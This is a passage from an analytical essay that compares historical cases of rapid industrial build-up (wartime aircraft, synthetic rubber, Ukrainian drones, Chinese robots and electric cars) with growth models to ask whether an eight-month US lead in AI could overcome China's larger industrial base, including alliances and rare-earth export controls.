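Until 1940, American companies built aircraft largely by hand. They made fewer than 4,000 civilian and military planes in 1938, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 a year. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes this goal as an increase from little more than 2,000 planes a year to 4,000 a month.

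The industry's floor space grew from 13 million square feet in January 1940 to 175 million in December 1943, doubling roughly once a year. Output grew even faster. The weight of military airframes (aircraft without their engines) delivered rose more than 40-fold between 1940 and 1944, as factories replaced handwork with assembly lines.

The United States also had the world's largest car industry to draw on, but car plants could not simply start making aircraft.

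| Way of adding capacity | Average time to full production |
|---|---|
| Extending a plant that already made aircraft | 21 months |
| Building a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Switching an aircraft plant to a different type | 28 months |
| Building a new assembly plant | 31 months |

Converting a car-engine plant took as long as building a new engine plant because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building took to put up. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who ran much of the early programme, had expected new plants to reach quantity production in 12 to 18 months, according to Time's *Production Fact Fancy*. New assembly plants needed 18 months just to produce their first acceptable aircraft.

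Existing aircraft plants were therefore most valuable at the start. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. The older plants, with their new extensions, had to supply aircraft for the first year of the war. Extending a plant instead of building a new one saved ten months, enough time for fighter output to grow about 2.4-fold at its wartime rate.

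The car industry could contribute more when the new product was more like a car. In 1940, more than 70% of the munitions it delivered were motor vehicles and parts, which required little or no conversion. Aircraft engines were less familiar, but car companies eventually built well over half of those made during the war. They also made many aircraft parts, but only Ford and a division of General Motors assembled complete aircraft on a large scale.

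Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how slow that last step could be. It delivered its first bombers in September 1942, but a year later army officials were so worried about its progress that they suggested a government takeover. By August 1944 it was making 428 bombers a month. At its peak, the plant produced half as much airframe weight a month as the whole German aircraft industry did at its own peak.

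The history credits the car industry mainly with supplying managers and engineers, and "to a lesser extent" machinery and buildings. Even so, more of the machinery was usable than its owners had predicted. Car companies said they could switch only 10% to 15% of their machine tools to munitions, but by June 1942, 66% were on war work. The companies had reason to give a low figure, since none wanted to stop making cars while its competitors carried on. Owners of robot-filled factories might be just as reluctant to convert at the start of a physical takeoff, and their estimates of what their equipment could do would deserve the same suspicion.

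The official history suggests that early foreign orders also brought peak aircraft production in the United States forward by as much as a year. Britain and France began buying American aircraft in 1938 and had committed $123 million to factory expansion and faster production by February 1941, only about 3% of what the United States invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

An argument over profits then delayed American aircraft contracts for part of the summer of 1940. Congress had lowered the limit on profits from these contracts to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign them. Seven weeks after Congress provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33.

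By 1943 the United States had more factories than it could use. Deliveries still ran late because of poor management and shortages of materials and labour, according to the history. AI might help most with management. It could also have warned planners about some bad investments, such as a $23 million plant in New Orleans that made only two aircraft before the war ended.

### Rubber and drones

The car industry used about half of America's rubber in 1939, nearly all of it natural. In early 1942 Japan captured the South-East Asian plantations that had supplied most of this rubber. American output of synthetic rubber then grew 4.65-fold a year, a rate of 100-fold in three years. Denain and Rivière note that it took four years to build the industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

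That is about as long as the aircraft industry, which started from a much stronger position, took to reach its peak. The two products are too different for a close comparison, but the lack of rubber plants evidently didn't make the United States take much longer. Its oil refiners, chemical companies and tyre makers between them understood most of the process and the equipment. A country without those industries would probably have needed far longer.

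Ukraine's drone industry started even smaller. Its best-known product is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. Production began in workshops rather than ordinary factories and grew to more than two million drones a year.

Drone output from the Ukrainian workshops grew much faster than the annual growth factor of 1.32 in Denain and Rivière's table. At that rate, an industry making 2,000 drones a year would need about 25 years to reach two million. The figure covers world production and is probably lower because the existing world market was much larger.

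Ukraine's drone makers could grow so fast because the product was simple and its parts were already on sale. Hobby and commercial drones use the same kinds of motors, cameras, batteries and controllers, many of them made in China. Ukraine needed people to assemble and improve the drones much more than it needed its own industrial base. Humanoid robots are harder to start making in a workshop, because precision reducers are already the part closest to running short.

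Combined artillery shell production in the United States and the European Union grew only 1.7-fold per year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, much more slowly than American fighter production in the 1940s. Shells are simpler than robots or aircraft, and both economies had enormous industries to draw on. But neither government had turned its whole economy over to the war, and a large industrial base helps only if its owners are willing to redirect it.

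### How Japan lost its lead in robots

At the end of 2004, Japan had 50 times as many industrial robots as China. Twelve years later, China had more.

| End of year | Robots in Japan | Robots in China | Japan's stock divided by China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 356,483 | 7,096 | 50 |
| 2012 | 310,508 | 96,924 | 3.2 |
| 2015 | about 286,600 | about 256,400 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 287,323 | 349,470 | 0.8 |
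| 2024 | 450,455 | 2,027,190 | 0.2 |

The 2004 figures come from UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a United Nations survey, and the 2012 figures from *World Robotics 2013 Industrial Robots* (2013). The 2016 figures come from the Japan Robot Association's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, which also lists growth rates from which China's 2015 stock can be calculated. A later edition of that table covers 2024.

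China's stock of industrial robots grew by an average of 38% a year between 2004 and 2016, doubling about every two years, while Japan's shrank by nearly 2% a year. At those rates, a Japanese lead twice as large would have lasted only about two years longer.

Japan's decline made little difference to when China overtook it. China would still have passed Japan in early 2017 if Japan's robot stock had stayed at its 2004 level. Japan's original lead was also smaller than it looks, because until 2000 Japan counted simpler machines that other countries left out. Part of its later decline came from those machines reaching the end of their service lives.

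In 2013 the industry's own forecaster, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), expected Japan to still be ahead in 2016, with 312,900 robots to China's 215,800. China ended up with 62% more robots than the IFR had forecast for it.

Some of the error arose because the sales figures behind the forecast left out robots from Chinese makers. But most of it seems to have come from underestimating sales growth. IFR had forecast total sales of 38,000 robots in China in 2016, but foreign suppliers alone sold 48,100 there in 2015, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016). Forecasts of today's leads may be no better, especially if they assume that a fast-growing country will soon slow down.

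Japan lost its lead because its factories bought fewer robots. Annual robot sales in Japan fell from 44,000 in 2005 to 12,767 in 2009, during the financial crisis, and had recovered to only about 38,600 by 2016. Japanese car and electronics companies were building many of their new plants abroad, including in China, so much of their demand for robots moved too. China was industrialising rapidly and had far more work left to automate.

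Japan's lead in making robots lasted much longer. Japanese suppliers more than doubled their production between 2010 and 2016, to 152,600 robots, or 52% of the world's supply, according to IFR's *Robots* (2017). Joe Gemma, then IFR's president, described Japan as a country "where even robots are assembled by robots". So in the year China overtook it, Japan probably had the closest thing in the world to a robot industry that copies itself.

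Japan lost its lead in installed robots because it exported three-quarters of the robots it made. It exported nearly 115,000 in 2016, more than the 87,000 that China installed from all sources. If Japanese factories had installed those robots, Japan would have stayed ahead that year, but they had no profitable use for them.

China caught up partly by buying robots from the leader. The IFR reports that Chinese suppliers provided only 31% of the robots installed in China in 2016. In a physical takeoff, a leading country would have a use for every robot it made and so a reason to stop exporting, and a country trying to catch up might find that nobody would sell to it.

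### Electric cars

Established carmakers seemed to have an advantage in electric cars too. According to the 2016 IFR summary, Japanese car plants had 1,276 industrial robots per 10,000 workers in 2015, American plants 1,218, German plants 1,147 and Chinese plants 392. Japanese companies also led in hybrid cars, which already combined batteries and electric motors with petrol engines.

The older car-making countries had three times as many robots per worker in their car plants as China, but this did not protect them from Chinese competition. China now makes most of the world's electric cars, and its output of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles rose roughly ninefold between 2020 and 2024. BYD, which began as a battery maker, sells more electric cars than any established carmaker.

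Established carmakers could reuse much of their factories for electric cars, which still need pressed bodies, paint, seats and an assembly line. Denain and Rivière report that a Ford plant in Louisville with 3 million square feet of floor space could switch to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. The bigger problem was that these companies had spent decades perfecting engines and gearboxes, which electric cars either don't need or need only in a much simpler form. The battery became the most important part, and Chinese companies had invested heavily in making it cheaply, with substantial government support. Today's lead in robot parts could similarly lose value if a new kind of motor or joint made precision reducers unnecessary.

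China already had a large industrial base before this victory, however. It made about 21 million cars in 2015, around 30% of the world's total. Its new electric-car companies were small, but they could hire from the world's largest car industry and buy from its suppliers, including some that had grown up around foreign carmakers' Chinese plants.

### Which kind of base mattered

In the other cases where a country came from behind, a large and varied industry was also a better guide to who would lead a decade later than having more of one particular product. Germany entered the Second World War with a much stronger air force than the United States, but the United States had far more general industry, above all in cars. Japan had more robots than China in 2004, but China was becoming a much larger manufacturer.

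Existing plants for the product itself gave a shorter advantage. They helped most in the first year or two, before anyone could finish a new factory, and they helped more when their old work was similar to the new product. So a country with many suitable robot and machinery plants could expect an early advantage in a physical takeoff, but the historical record gives much less reason to expect its lead in installed robots to last for several doublings.

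This is only limited encouragement for a country hoping to overtake China. China has both the largest stock of robots and the largest manufacturing industry, whereas Germany in 1939 and Japan in 2004 led in the product but not in industry as a whole. None of these cases shows a country with much less industry overtaking one with much more, though that may have happened elsewhere.

The choice of cases also affects the result. Denain and Rivière looked for industries that grew quickly, so their table omits industries that received large orders but failed to grow. Looking for leaders who lost their position creates the opposite bias, because it misses leads that lasted. Japan, for example, still has leading makers of precision reducers, even though it lost its lead in installed robots long ago. A lead in skills that take years to copy may last longer than a lead in machines that anyone can buy.

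Wartime growth depended on unusual government power. The American government paid for 89% of the investment in aircraft plants and stopped passenger car production after January 1942. When the orders ended, production collapsed. Demand for capable robots could be larger than any wartime demand and wouldn't have to end when a war does, but manufacturers might not have guaranteed orders.

All of this growth also relied on people, whom employers had to find and train. Aircraft can't be used to make more aircraft, so the industry grew by taking workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the economy. That allowed very fast growth for a few years but could not have continued for long. A self-copying industry might grow more slowly at first, because it would have to make more of its own equipment, but keep growing after a wartime industry would have run out of workers.

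The Japanese case also differs from a race between two automated economies because Japan's robot stock stood still or shrank while China's doubled between five and six times before it caught up. If Japan's stock had grown by 20% a year and China's growth had been the same, China would have needed about 27 years to overtake Japan instead of 12.

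## How large a head start could a better AI overcome?

If two self-copying industries double equally fast, the smaller one never catches up, but it always stays the same length of time behind. A country with a quarter of its rival's industry has to double twice to reach the rival's present size. If each doubling takes a year, it is two years behind. In general, an industry R times larger has a head start of

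T × log2(R),

where T is the doubling time and log2(R) is the number of doublings that make up the ratio. A country with better AI could cancel this head start by starting its loop earlier or by making the loop run faster.

### China's lead in years

China installed 9.2 times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, a lead of 3.2 doublings. Its lead is smaller on other measures of industry.

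| | China's figure divided by the American one | Doublings | Head start if doubling takes a year | Head start if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed in 2025 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 13 months |
| Robots in use, end of 2025 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 years | 10 months |
| Machine tools made | at least 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 years | 8 months |
| Electricity used | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 years | 5 months |
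| Manufacturing value added | 1.8 | 0.9 | 10 months | 3 months |

Binder's estimate for factories redesigned around robots is four months at the fast end. Any lead amounts to less time when the loop is faster.

The formula assumes that the industry can grow only from its existing base. This is a poor assumption for robot arms, because a country can use the rest of its economy to build them, and China's lead in arms put it less than a week ahead when investment was high. The assumption is better for whatever expands most slowly. China is 1.3 doublings ahead if that is electricity, and about two if it is precision machinery. The three-doubling lead based on robot installations is probably too large, particularly since installations measure how many robots a country buys rather than how many it can make.

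### How far ahead is American AI?

Most estimates from 2026 put American AI models four months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it seemed only about two months behind. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's model and the newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored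 78%.

This may explain why other reports describe almost no gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at around 3% in October. When both models can already do most of a test, a lead of a few percentage points may represent many months of progress.

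The Chinese company Moonshot AI reopened the argument in July with a much larger model, Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) disagreed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimating that Kimi K3 matched what the best American models could do 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier.

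For a physical takeoff, the more useful measure is how long China will need to match current American models. scaling01 estimates that the two fastest-improving Chinese companies would take 8.6 and 8.8 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. This gap is longer because the leading American company has been improving faster than the Chinese ones. The trend for China as a whole implies 11 months. These figures all compare released models, and American companies may have been holding back better ones.

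Later reports don't suggest the gap has closed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing institutes, places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, China's still-developing chip industry and a crackdown on copying American models. Eight months seems a reasonable middle figure.

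It is much less clear that the United States leads in robot control. In January the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place on RoboChallenge, a set of 30 everyday tasks that real robots attempt, ahead of a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Spirit AI's success rate was 50.33%, according to China Daily (2026). In June, The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reported that a Spirit AI model had also become the first Chinese model to lead RoboArena, a test that Nvidia helped to develop. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that the RoboArena result is based on few trials.

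Neither country's robots are close to doing all factory work. *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) lists the best success rate for each skill. Spirit AI's model scored highest at simple picking, with 85%, and Physical Intelligence's model scored highest at sorting objects into classes, with 52%. The best result with soft objects was 13.3%. Companies such as Tesla may have better systems that they don't enter in public tests.

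Executives at five Chinese robotics firms and industry analysts agreed in interviews with Reuters that American companies lead in some advanced robot AI (The Business Times, *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*, 2026). Investors put $14.1 billion into Chinese companies working on AI for robots in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. Those companies hope that China's factories will give them more real-world training data. An industrial lead could become a lead in robot AI if robots learn mainly from factory data. If general AI can simply control the robots, as Binder expects, the eight-month gap matters more.

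### What eight months would buy

If an industry doubles every T years, starting L years earlier makes it 2^(L/T) times larger at any given date than it would otherwise be. An eight-month head start makes it 1.2 times larger if it doubles every three years, 1.6 times larger if it doubles every year, and 4 times larger if it doubles every four months.

If industry doubled once a year, an eight-month lead in AI would not make up for any of the Chinese leads in the table. Industry would have to double about every six months for the AI lead to cancel China's lead in electricity, about every four months to cancel its lead in machine tools, and every two and a half months to cancel its ninefold lead in installations.

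These figures also assume that the better AI starts working in factories immediately. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, refitting American car plants to make robots would take at most four months longer than building new plants in China, which could use up half of the eight-month lead in AI. If the American companies needed new plants, they would start producing 15 to 18 months later than Chinese companies that broke ground on the same day. Even with the eight-month lead, they would be 7 to 10 months behind.

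China could also start building factories before its own AI was ready. If American companies announced AGI tomorrow, Chinese planners would have good reason to expect Chinese AGI within about a year, which is also how long it takes to build a robot factory in China. They could have the buildings, presses and power lines ready by the time the AI arrived. This would be risky because nobody would know exactly what kind of robot the factories should make, but China has made large industrial investments on less evidence.

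In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson applies similar arithmetic to a single company. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before anyone caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake it in that time. Davidson would bet against such fast growth immediately after AGI, since he expects doubling to take about a year. In a later note, he says monthly doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved itself very rapidly through better software.

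### If better AI makes the loop faster

Better AI might also run factories better, design machines that are easier to copy or find quicker ways to build. If the smaller industry grows at a rate g1 and the larger one at a lower rate g2, the smaller one overtakes after

ln(R)/(g1 − g2) years.

Suppose the larger industry is five times the size of the smaller one and doubles every 18 months. The smaller one overtakes it in about seven years if it doubles every year, and in about 1.7 years if it doubles every six months. The initial size ratio matters less here than the difference in growth rates, because the time to overtake depends only on the ratio's logarithm. Raising the ratio from five to ten would add three years in the slower case and nine months in the faster one.

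But the smaller industry has to keep growing faster for that long to catch up. If the rival gets equally good AI after eight months and then grows as fast, the smaller industry gains on it by a factor of only 1.2 in the slower case and 1.9 in the faster one. It is still far behind, and the ratio between their sizes doesn't change from then on.

The AI leader does best if its AI keeps improving and the rival always stays eight months behind. Suppose the leader's industry starts with a doubling time of one year, and each year of AI progress halves that time. Because the rival is eight months behind, its doubling time is always about 1.6 times the leader's. On these assumptions, the leader overcomes a fivefold deficit in about two and a half years. By then, however, its industry would be doubling every ten weeks. If construction or some other physical process stopped doubling times from falling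 below, say, six months, the rival would reach the same limit soon after the leader, and the leader would lose its advantage in speed.

### When larger economies grow faster

So far, a country's growth rate hasn't depended on the size of its economy, but learning and research could make larger economies grow faster. Davidson thinks this is likely after AGI, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. If he is right, a larger starting base could be much more valuable.

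In his simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output, so it equals kY. Output then follows

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is output at the start. The first doubling takes 1/(2kY0) years, the next takes half as long, and so on. The times add up to 1/(kY0), at which point output in the formula becomes infinite. No real economy could do this, but the date is a convenient measure of when growth would run up against physical limits.

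If two economies of size 5 and 1 have the same k, and the larger one doubles in the first year, its runaway date is two years away and the smaller one's is ten. After 18 months, the larger economy has grown fourfold and the smaller one by 18%, so the ratio between them has risen from 5 to 17. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at 5.

The runaway date depends only on the product kY0, so if one economy starts at a fifth of its rival's size but has five times the k, both run away after two years. The smaller economy remains a fifth of its rival's size throughout, so it needs an even higher k to overtake. With six times its rival's k, it draws level after about 19 months, having grown 25-fold.

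Size has about as much influence in this model as it plausibly could. The growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, which is the fast end of the range that Davidson and Hadshar estimated from experience curves. At the slow end, the growth rate doubles only after the economy has doubled five times. If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings of the economy, the smaller country needs a k that is R^(1/n) times higher to match the larger country's runaway date.

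| Doublings in size before the growth rate doubles | k needed against a base 2.5 times larger | Against a base 5 times larger | Against a base 9.2 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 5 times | 9.2 times |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

To overcome a head start in this model, a better AI would have to raise k, which stands for everything that affects growth apart from size: how much a country reinvests, how many machines its machines can make, how quickly it builds, and how much its industry learns as it grows. Davidson's chart uses the same k for every country, so it doesn't show what a lead in AI would do.

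Binder calculates that running factories around the clock raises the growth rate by about 40%, and that redesigning production with existing technology might multiply it by 1.2 to 2.5. Improvements like these would be enough to overcome the head start in many of the cases in the lower two rows. A fivefold or ninefold advantage would almost certainly require new technology.

A country only gains ground from what its AI can do and its rival's AI can't. A model eight months behind could probably also schedule a night shift or design a factory without a canteen. The advantage would have to come from harder problems, such as inventing a motor without rare-earth magnets or a joint without a precision reducer, where the better AI might be far ahead or only slightly ahead. The United States may also start with a lower k than China, because it builds more slowly and invests a smaller share of its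 output.

The number of AI systems matters as well as their quality. As scaling01 notes, a country with many of the newest chips can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than one with fewer, older chips. Two countries with equally good models could therefore have very different amounts of AI at work in their factories and laboratories.

Davidson cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, as a precedent for a technological lead overcoming a small base. A similar rise after AGI would take the American share from about 25% to 70%. (He presumably means an eightfold rise relative to the rest of the world, since eight times 25% is more than 100%.) But Britain had generations to make this gain, while its rivals industrialised slowly. An American lead of eight months would have to produce the same effect much faster.

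### Four forecasts

Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production follows from the earlier-start formula with a doubling time of one year. It assumes that the two countries begin at the same size and grow quickly from the first day, but in Binder's own model of the changeover, growth is slow at first. At today's working hours, an economy takes about six years to quadruple. A country two years behind has doubled by then, so the leader is twice its size, rising to about three times once both economies reach full speed. That advantage would roughly cancel China's lead in electricity.

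For Binder, it matters when a country uses the technology, not when it invents it. If the United States refused to allow automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base, however good American AI was.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the country that leads in AI to win much more decisively. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that multiplying robot factories would give it the "production capacity to dominate in pure materiel". He suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leader's economy would far surpass its rivals' within a decade at most.

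At those growth rates, a short lead in AI would not overcome a ninefold deficit. In three years, the longest lead that Aschenbrenner discusses, an economy growing 30% a year would slightly more than double. In a decade it would grow about 14-fold, which would overcome the deficit only if the rival grew no more than about 4% a year. His argument about production therefore requires the rival to lack comparable AI for most of the decade.

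Aschenbrenner's argument relies more on the quality of weapons than on their number. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition faced the world's fourth-largest army and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be just as decisive. If so, China's larger industry might not help it. But the argument assumes that AI can turn a year or two of extra research into weapons that work, and that the leader has enough factories to make them before its rival catches up. Cyberattacks are an exception, since they need hardly any factories.

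Aschenbrenner doesn't think the United States is sure to keep its lead in AI. China could steal American models or outbuild the United States. In the decade before he wrote, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. He expects the largest AI data centres to need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of all US electricity use. At its 2025 pace, China adds that much supply in less than two years. A lead in electricity supply could therefore shorten a rival's lead in AI before any robots start copying themselves.

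The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a far faster loop. He guesses that the world could be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, if AI directs the whole effort and governments waive most regulations. To reach a billion in a year from the annual rate of 64,000 that humanoid makers reached in the third quarter of 2026, output would have to double about every 26 days. Starting from ten million a year, it would still have to double about every eight weeks.

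At such speeds, an eight-month lead in AI would easily outweigh a larger industrial base. If output doubled every eight weeks, it would grow about 20-fold in that time, and that is twice China's lead in robot installations. But the estimate assumes that superintelligence could remove physical bottlenecks, such as the shortage of reducers, almost at once. The first wave would also depend on converting existing car plants, and China has the world's largest car industry. So even in Kokotajlo's scenario, the existing base could matter during the first few months.

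In January 2026, on Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discussed the opposite outcome, in which authoritarian states lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. The figures above suggest that China could do this if industry doubles once a year and the AI gap stays near eight months. China would fail if industry doubled every few weeks, if American AI kept the American loop substantially faster, or if China never got comparable AI. The outcome depends mainly on whether the rival catches up in AI before the leader's factories have time to multiply.

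Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. They probably chose 30 years because economies have recently doubled about that often, so an economy twice as large resembles the same economy 30 years later. The comparison doesn't work when an economy is larger because it has more people and factories. China's manufacturing output is already nearly twice America's, but its technology is not 30 years ahead. To turn a larger industry into better weapons, China would also need research at least as good as its rival's, and after AGI the quality of that research would depend largely on its AI.

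## Could a country with better AI use another country's factories?

Comparing an American lead in AI with a Chinese lead in industry leaves out international trade in AI services, robots and parts. An American AI company could start directing a factory in Stuttgart within weeks, while building a copy of that factory in America might take two years. The country with the best AI could use far more industry than it has at home, if other countries let it and it is willing to share its AI.

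### Why much of the new industry might be abroad

In the Forethought essay, Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, where most workers and factories already are. American AI companies would compete to sell cognitive labour to those factories, and the factories would make many of the first capable robots. Those robots would build the next generation in the same places, so the new industry would stay spread across the world.

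The United States could still import the robots. Foundries, power stations and towns full of parts suppliers would be much harder to import, and these parts of the loop take longer to build.

Who would profit depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose AI adds €100 million a year to a German machine maker's earnings and the computing costs €10 million. A single seller could charge nearly €100 million. If several companies offered equally good AI, they would undercut each other until the price was close to €10 million, and the German company would keep about €90 million. Davidson expects the manufacturing to happen in Germany in both cases.

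A slightly worse competitor would also limit what a single seller could charge. If a Chinese model added €80 million at the same computing cost, the German company could earn €70 million by using it, so it would pay the American seller no more than €30 million. Chinese models are about eight months behind, so they could limit the price even if one American company were far ahead of other American companies.

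Whoever gets a factory's profit decides whether and where to reinvest it. Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually buy most of the world's factories. They would then receive the income, but a government can seize a factory on its territory. A factory's location probably matters more for military power than who owns it.

### Counting robots by alliance

If American AI could direct allied factories, China's industry should be compared with that of the whole alliance. IFR's figures for 2025 show about 130,000 robot installations in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together, against 354,000 in China. China's lead is 3.2 doublings over the United States alone but 1.4 over the four countries combined, and it is smaller still on other measures.

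| | China's figure divided by the American one | Doublings | China's figure divided by the four allies' total | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2025 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots in use, end of 2024 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Machine tools made, 2025 | about 5 | 2.3 | about 1.3, without Korea | 0.4 |
| Electricity used, 2025 | 2.5 | 1.3 | about 1.7 | 0.7 |

The machine tool row uses a newer US figure. In *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, Sun (2026) puts US imports at $5.8 billion of an $11.4 billion market. Sun's estimate of the growth needed to replace those imports implies US output of about $7 billion. The electricity row is based on the assumption that Japan, South Korea and Germany together use roughly half as much as the United States.

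If industry doubled once a year, an eight-month lead in AI would be worth two-thirds of a doubling. That is more than China's lead over the four countries in robots in use or machine tools, and about equal to its lead in electricity. China's lead over the United States alone is larger than two-thirds of a doubling on every measure.

Adding more allies to the installation count helps less. Germany accounts for 41% of the European Union's installations, so the rest of the EU would add only about 35,000 robots. Even if every country except China joined, the total would be 249,000 installations, and China would still be half a doubling ahead.

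But many of the robots that China installs come from companies in the allied countries. Foreign suppliers provided about 159,000 of them in 2025, more than the four allied countries installed in total. If those robots had gone to the allies instead, the allies would have installed 289,000 and China 195,000. Suppliers could not simply redirect them all, because some are built in China, and the Chinese government could keep those plants running. Still, an alliance that wanted more robots could change the installation figures quickly.

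Adding up the allies' robots assumes the four countries would act as one economy. American companies would have to offer their best AI to Japanese and German manufacturers on acceptable terms. Those manufacturers would have to sell robots and machine tools to each other before selling to China, which is a large customer. Their governments would also have to agree on where to build the new plants, since each would probably want them at home.

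Davidson argues that, if larger economies grow faster, trading blocs matter more than countries. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if everyone got AGI at the same time, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. The United States and its allies together have more than half of world output, so they could outgrow the rest. But a majority of GDP may not be the majority that matters for a physical takeoff, because GDP includes services such as haircuts and hospital care, and China installs more robots than all other countries combined.

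The members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry about each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this, but a country asked to send its best machines to an ally might want those commitments first.

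### What China needs from others

*Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that China's robot makers still rely heavily on imported torque sensors and six-axis force sensors, which measure pushing and twisting in every direction. A robot fitting a bearing needs these measurements to detect that the part has jammed. A robot stacking boxes can work without them, or with less accurate estimates based on the current its motors draw. Losing these imports would therefore hurt China most in precise assembly, which robot factories still leave to people.

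The same paper lists limited access to advanced AI chips as a weakness, both for training and for running the models that control robots. This could matter more than the sensors, because the supply of chips limits how many factories AI can direct at once.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer also point out that Chinese developers often struggle to get data from the country's factories, and that some industry leaders want the government to open up the data held by its agencies and state-owned companies. China's hundreds of thousands of factories will not improve its robot AI if their owners do not share their data.

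### What others need from China

The clearest dependence in the other direction is on rare-earth magnets, which are in most robot joints because they let a small motor produce a large force. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium required for high-performance magnets. This rule is still in force. In October 2025 China announced wider controls covering five more elements and, for the first time, foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. It soon suspended these wider controls as part of a truce with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now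 runs until 10 January 2027. If the wider controls returned, a third country could no longer freely resell goods containing Chinese material.

China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, in this case until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It still bans the sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American military.

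The licences immediately and sharply cut China's magnet exports to the United States, which fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). By August 2026 they had recovered to 512 tonnes a month, still 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July. Exports to Germany were 22% lower than a year earlier.

Japan has faced tighter limits since its prime minister made comments about Taiwan. Its magnet imports from China fell 52% in the year to July, to 111 tonnes, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. They recovered to about 212 tonnes in August, still 17% below the previous year. China had also sold Japan no tungsten carbide for six months. For a physical takeoff, this may be as serious as the fall in magnet imports, because tungsten carbide is the usual material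 for machine tools' cutting edges. Exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan were down 94.7% in August, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

China's total magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026 and flowed freely to most countries, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026), so China has not run short of magnets. It can evidently restrict individual customers while the rest of its trade continues. Because the United States buys many of its robots from Japan, limits on magnet exports to Japan can also affect American factories.

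The tonnages indicate pressure but don't measure lost production, since Japanese companies may have used up stocks or bought elsewhere. A monthly figure can also swing because of a few large orders. Today's humanoid makers need very little magnet material. If each robot used 3 kg of magnets, even the 46.4 tonnes of May 2025 would be enough for 15,000 robots a month, provided carmakers and everyone else got none.

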